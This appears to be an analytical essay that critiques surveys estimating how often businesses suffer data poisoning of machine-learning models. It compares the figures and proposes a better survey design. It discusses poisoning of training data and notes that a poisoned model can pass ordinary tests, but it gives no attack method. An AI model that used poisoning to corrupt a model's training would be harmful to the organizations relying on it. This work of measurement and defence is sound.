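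Phishing was 38 times as common as ransomware in the government's survey but less than twice as common in IO's. We would expect IO's rates to be this close together if many respondents ticked boxes carelessly. The difference could also arise because IO surveyed companies with security managers, whereas most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees. Larger companies do report more breaches and attacks, with DSIT putting the share at 69% for large businesses.

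IO's figure of 26% for data poisoning can't be the rate for British businesses in general. About half of the affected businesses in the government's survey had experienced only phishing, which leaves about 21% of all businesses with any other kind of breach or attack. Only 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it.

### Innocent explanations for the gap

IO's victim rate is about 18 times the rate in the 2022 questionnaire. Surveys have differed this much before without proof that respondents were wrong. Two national surveys of defensive gun use in the US gave estimates of about 116,000 and 2.5 million incidents a year, a 22-fold difference. The National Academies committee that reviewed them found that they differed in population, period and questions. It considered Hemenway's explanation possible but unproven. On some sensitive subjects, the error goes the other way.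 People under arrest, for example, are much more likely to conceal drug use than to invent it.

The gap could partly come from the surveys covering different populations. IO's question covered a whole business, not just the respondent's own AI systems. If each system had a 1.4% chance of being poisoned, independently of the others, a company with 21 systems, as some large companies have, would have a 26% chance of at least one case. But this would explain the whole gap only if IO's typical respondent worked at such a company and heard about every case.

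IO's respondents answered in 2025, after companies had adopted far more AI, which could explain part of the increase. But IO asked only about the previous 12 months, while the earlier questionnaire covered any circumvention respondents had ever experienced. That difference should have made IO's figure lower.

**Different definitions.** Follow-up questions can remove a large share of reported incidents. In its official survey, DSIT uses them to exclude attacks that software stopped and accidental breaches. Of the businesses that reported a breach or attack, 44% were counted as victims of a cyber crime. If the same share of IO's poisoning reports remained after such questions, IO's figure would fall from 26% to 11%. In the 2022 questionnaire, only 5 of the 24 people who reported a circumvention described an attack on a model, a proportion that would reduce IO's figure to about 5%. Neither proportion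 comes from poisoning reports, so these lower figures are only illustrations.

Victims may also be more willing than others to answer. Florêncio and Herley show that if victims are five times as likely to respond, a survey of a rare crime will overstate its frequency about fivefold. They suspect this happened in a 2007 phishing survey by Gartner, which found ten times as many victims as other methods did. But poisoning victims would have to be 24 times as likely to respond as everyone else to turn a true rate of 1.4% into 26%, which is hard to believe of a general survey about information security.

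Several of these explanations could be true at once. A modest effect from each would be enough, because they multiply.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

Self-reports can also understate how often incidents occur. In the technical report on its survey, DSIT warns that organizations can report only the breaches they have detected, and that those with serious incidents may be less inclined to take part. Both problems apply to poisoning, and missed incidents are probably more common there because a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests.

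If companies notice one poisoning case in five, a reported victim rate of 1.4% means that about 7% have suffered poisoning. If they notice one in ten, the true rate is about 14%. So the lower figure from the 2022 questionnaire isn't necessarily the safer estimate.

The next table shows how many companies would actually have suffered poisoning if 26% of respondents reported it, accounting for both missed cases and mistaken answers.

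| False-yes rate | Companies notice every case | They notice half | They notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 52% | Impossible |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | Impossible |
| 20% | 8% | 15% | 75% |
| 25% | 1% | 3% | 13% |

The entries marked "impossible" would require more than 100% of companies to be victims. The remaining estimates run from 1% to 75%. False yeses raise the survey figure and undetected cases lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Small changes in the assumed error rates can also change the estimate greatly. If companies notice every case, raising the false-yes rate from 20% to 25% cuts the estimate by more than four-fifths. IO reports neither a false-yes rate nor a detection rate, so its 26% is consistent with poisoning being either rare or common.

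### How independent are the surveys?

Both surveys ranked poisoning first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would usually be. Grosse and colleagues chose the attacks for their questionnaire from the top of the 2020 ranking and included only five real ones. If their respondents had no preference, poisoning would still have had a one-in-five chance of coming first, and a higher chance if being described first gave it an advantage.

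The second survey left out attacks that got no votes in the first, which also made the two surveys look more alike. An attack could have been left out by chance. If one organization in twenty considered the supply chain its biggest danger, there would be a 24% chance that none of the 28 organizations in the first survey would pick it.

Some respondents also confused the attacks. Five people who called evasion irrelevant gave reasons that concerned training data, such as its high quality, which are arguments against the relevance of poisoning. Another respondent, asked about membership inference, described users who tested different comments to find out what a spam filter would block and then shared the results, which is closer to evasion. Such mistakes blur the differences between attacks, and because evasion came a close second, a few could affect the order.

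The interests of the people running a survey can also bias its results, though this is harder to quantify. Florêncio and Herley quote other researchers' complaint that security vendors and police forces, who collect many of the statistics, have a "vested interest in under- or over-reporting". Florêncio and Herley worked at Microsoft, as did the 2020 interviewers. Ten of the organizations in those interviews relied on machine-learning services of the kind Microsoft sells, and one respondent expected such providers to supply robust algorithms. If any of these organizations were Microsoft's customers, they may have stressed the dangers they wanted it to deal with, but the paper on the interviews doesn't say how many were.

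### What holds up

The unprompted answers in the 2022 questionnaire avoid the problems of showing respondents a list of attacks. Respondents named poisoning seven times and evasion three times. That lead could easily be luck, since ten coin tosses would split at least as unevenly about a third of the time. But they mentioned conventional security 35 times, and a 35 to 7 split between it and poisoning would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 tries. The evidence that conventional security is more prominent in people's daily work is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of attacks on models.

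The researchers' interpretation of the answers adds some error. Two of them categorized the answers separately, disagreed on 37 of 232 labels, and counted only the labels they agreed on. This may have excluded a few mentions of poisoning, but even with three times as many mentions, poisoning would still rank well behind ordinary security.

The reasons people give show whether a concern makes sense, though not how common it is. A financial technology company told the Microsoft interviewers that it used machine learning to suggest products and worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". The comparison supports the guess that the chatbot's failure influenced the answers, but the company was also describing a real way a corrupted model could hurt its business. Some reasons for dismissing poisoning, such as having collected all the data in-house, are just as specific.

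Practitioners' answers about access are the most reliable evidence. The National Academies committee suggests that people can answer objective questions about what they did more reliably than questions about intent. Whether outsiders can alter a dataset is an objective question, while recognizing an attack requires judging somebody's motives. In the survey of 271 practitioners, 6.6% said that third parties could access their training data, 71.6% said they couldn't, and 34.6% said that third parties could submit inputs to their model. For the two kinds of access to be equally common, 28% of the whole sample, or about two in five of those who said third parties couldn't access their training data, would have to be wrong. Some of them probably are wrong, since several interviewees in other studies had never checked. But an error that large seems unlikely, so direct access for poisoning is very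 probably rarer than access for evasion. The comparison doesn't cover data that companies copy from public sources.

### A better survey

A survey could avoid most of these errors without any new methods. For the UK government's survey, DSIT already draws businesses at random from a commercial database and contacts most of them by telephone, so researchers know which population the answers describe and can calculate margins of error. A survey on poisoning should sample organizations that train or fine-tune models, with a separate group for those that only buy them. Researchers should interview someone who knows where the training data comes from as well as someone in security.

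Asking volunteers to prove their identity is a poor way to screen out unreliable respondents. When Pew asked respondents for names and addresses to match against voter records, about half refused. Only 3% of those who refused showed a strong tendency to say yes to everything, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Requiring a match would therefore have removed many reliable respondents. A survey that made companies identify themselves before admitting to an attack might have the same problem.

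The question about incidents needs a precise definition. It could read, "In the last 12 months, has anyone deliberately altered data that your organization used to train or fine-tune a model, in order to change how the model behaves?" Separate questions would cover false documents in a chatbot's search collection and poisoned models from a supplier.

The list of incidents should also contain a decoy, an attack that could not have happened. Pew's Fizzypress is a good model because it was listed with five real platforms and an honest person had no reason to claim to use it. The decoy in the 2022 questionnaire was easier to misread. Researchers can use the share of respondents who choose the decoy to correct the total. If 26% reported poisoning, 15% reported the impossible attack, and respondents with no poisoning incident falsely reported one at that same 15% rate, the corrected figure would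 be about 13%.

Respondents who report poisoning should then describe what data changed, who could have changed it, how the company found out and why it ruled out an accident. Two reviewers could independently sort these descriptions into confirmed, possible and mistaken cases. They should also count linked events once, as DSIT does with crimes, so that a break-in that leads to a poisoned dataset isn't recorded as two incidents. Respondents who report no poisoning should also say whether they have any way to detect it. Otherwise, a company that checks its data every week and one that never checks would give the same "no".

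To rank the attacks, respondents should judge likelihood and impact separately. They could estimate how many out of 100 organizations like theirs will suffer each attack in the next year, and then what one attack would cost. Researchers should vary the order of the attacks from person to person, which Grosse and colleagues weren't able to do. They should also publish the median cost as well as the average, because a few wild guesses can dominate an average. Florêncio and Herley calculate that one person who claims a $50,000 loss in a survey of 1,000 adds $10 billion to an estimate for a population of 200 million.

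The main obstacle is sample size. The government's survey reached 2,112 businesses, of which about 650 would be using, adopting or considering AI. If 1.4% of those had suffered poisoning and noticed, the survey would find about nine real cases. At the false-yes rates in the Pew survey, it would also find about 40 to 65 mistaken ones, so respondents' descriptions are essential for telling them apart. Measuring a rate of 1.4% to within half a percentage point would take a random sample of about 2,200 organizations that train models. A cheaper start would be to add the definition, the decoy and the follow-up questions to an existing official survey and publish every description that respondents agree to share.
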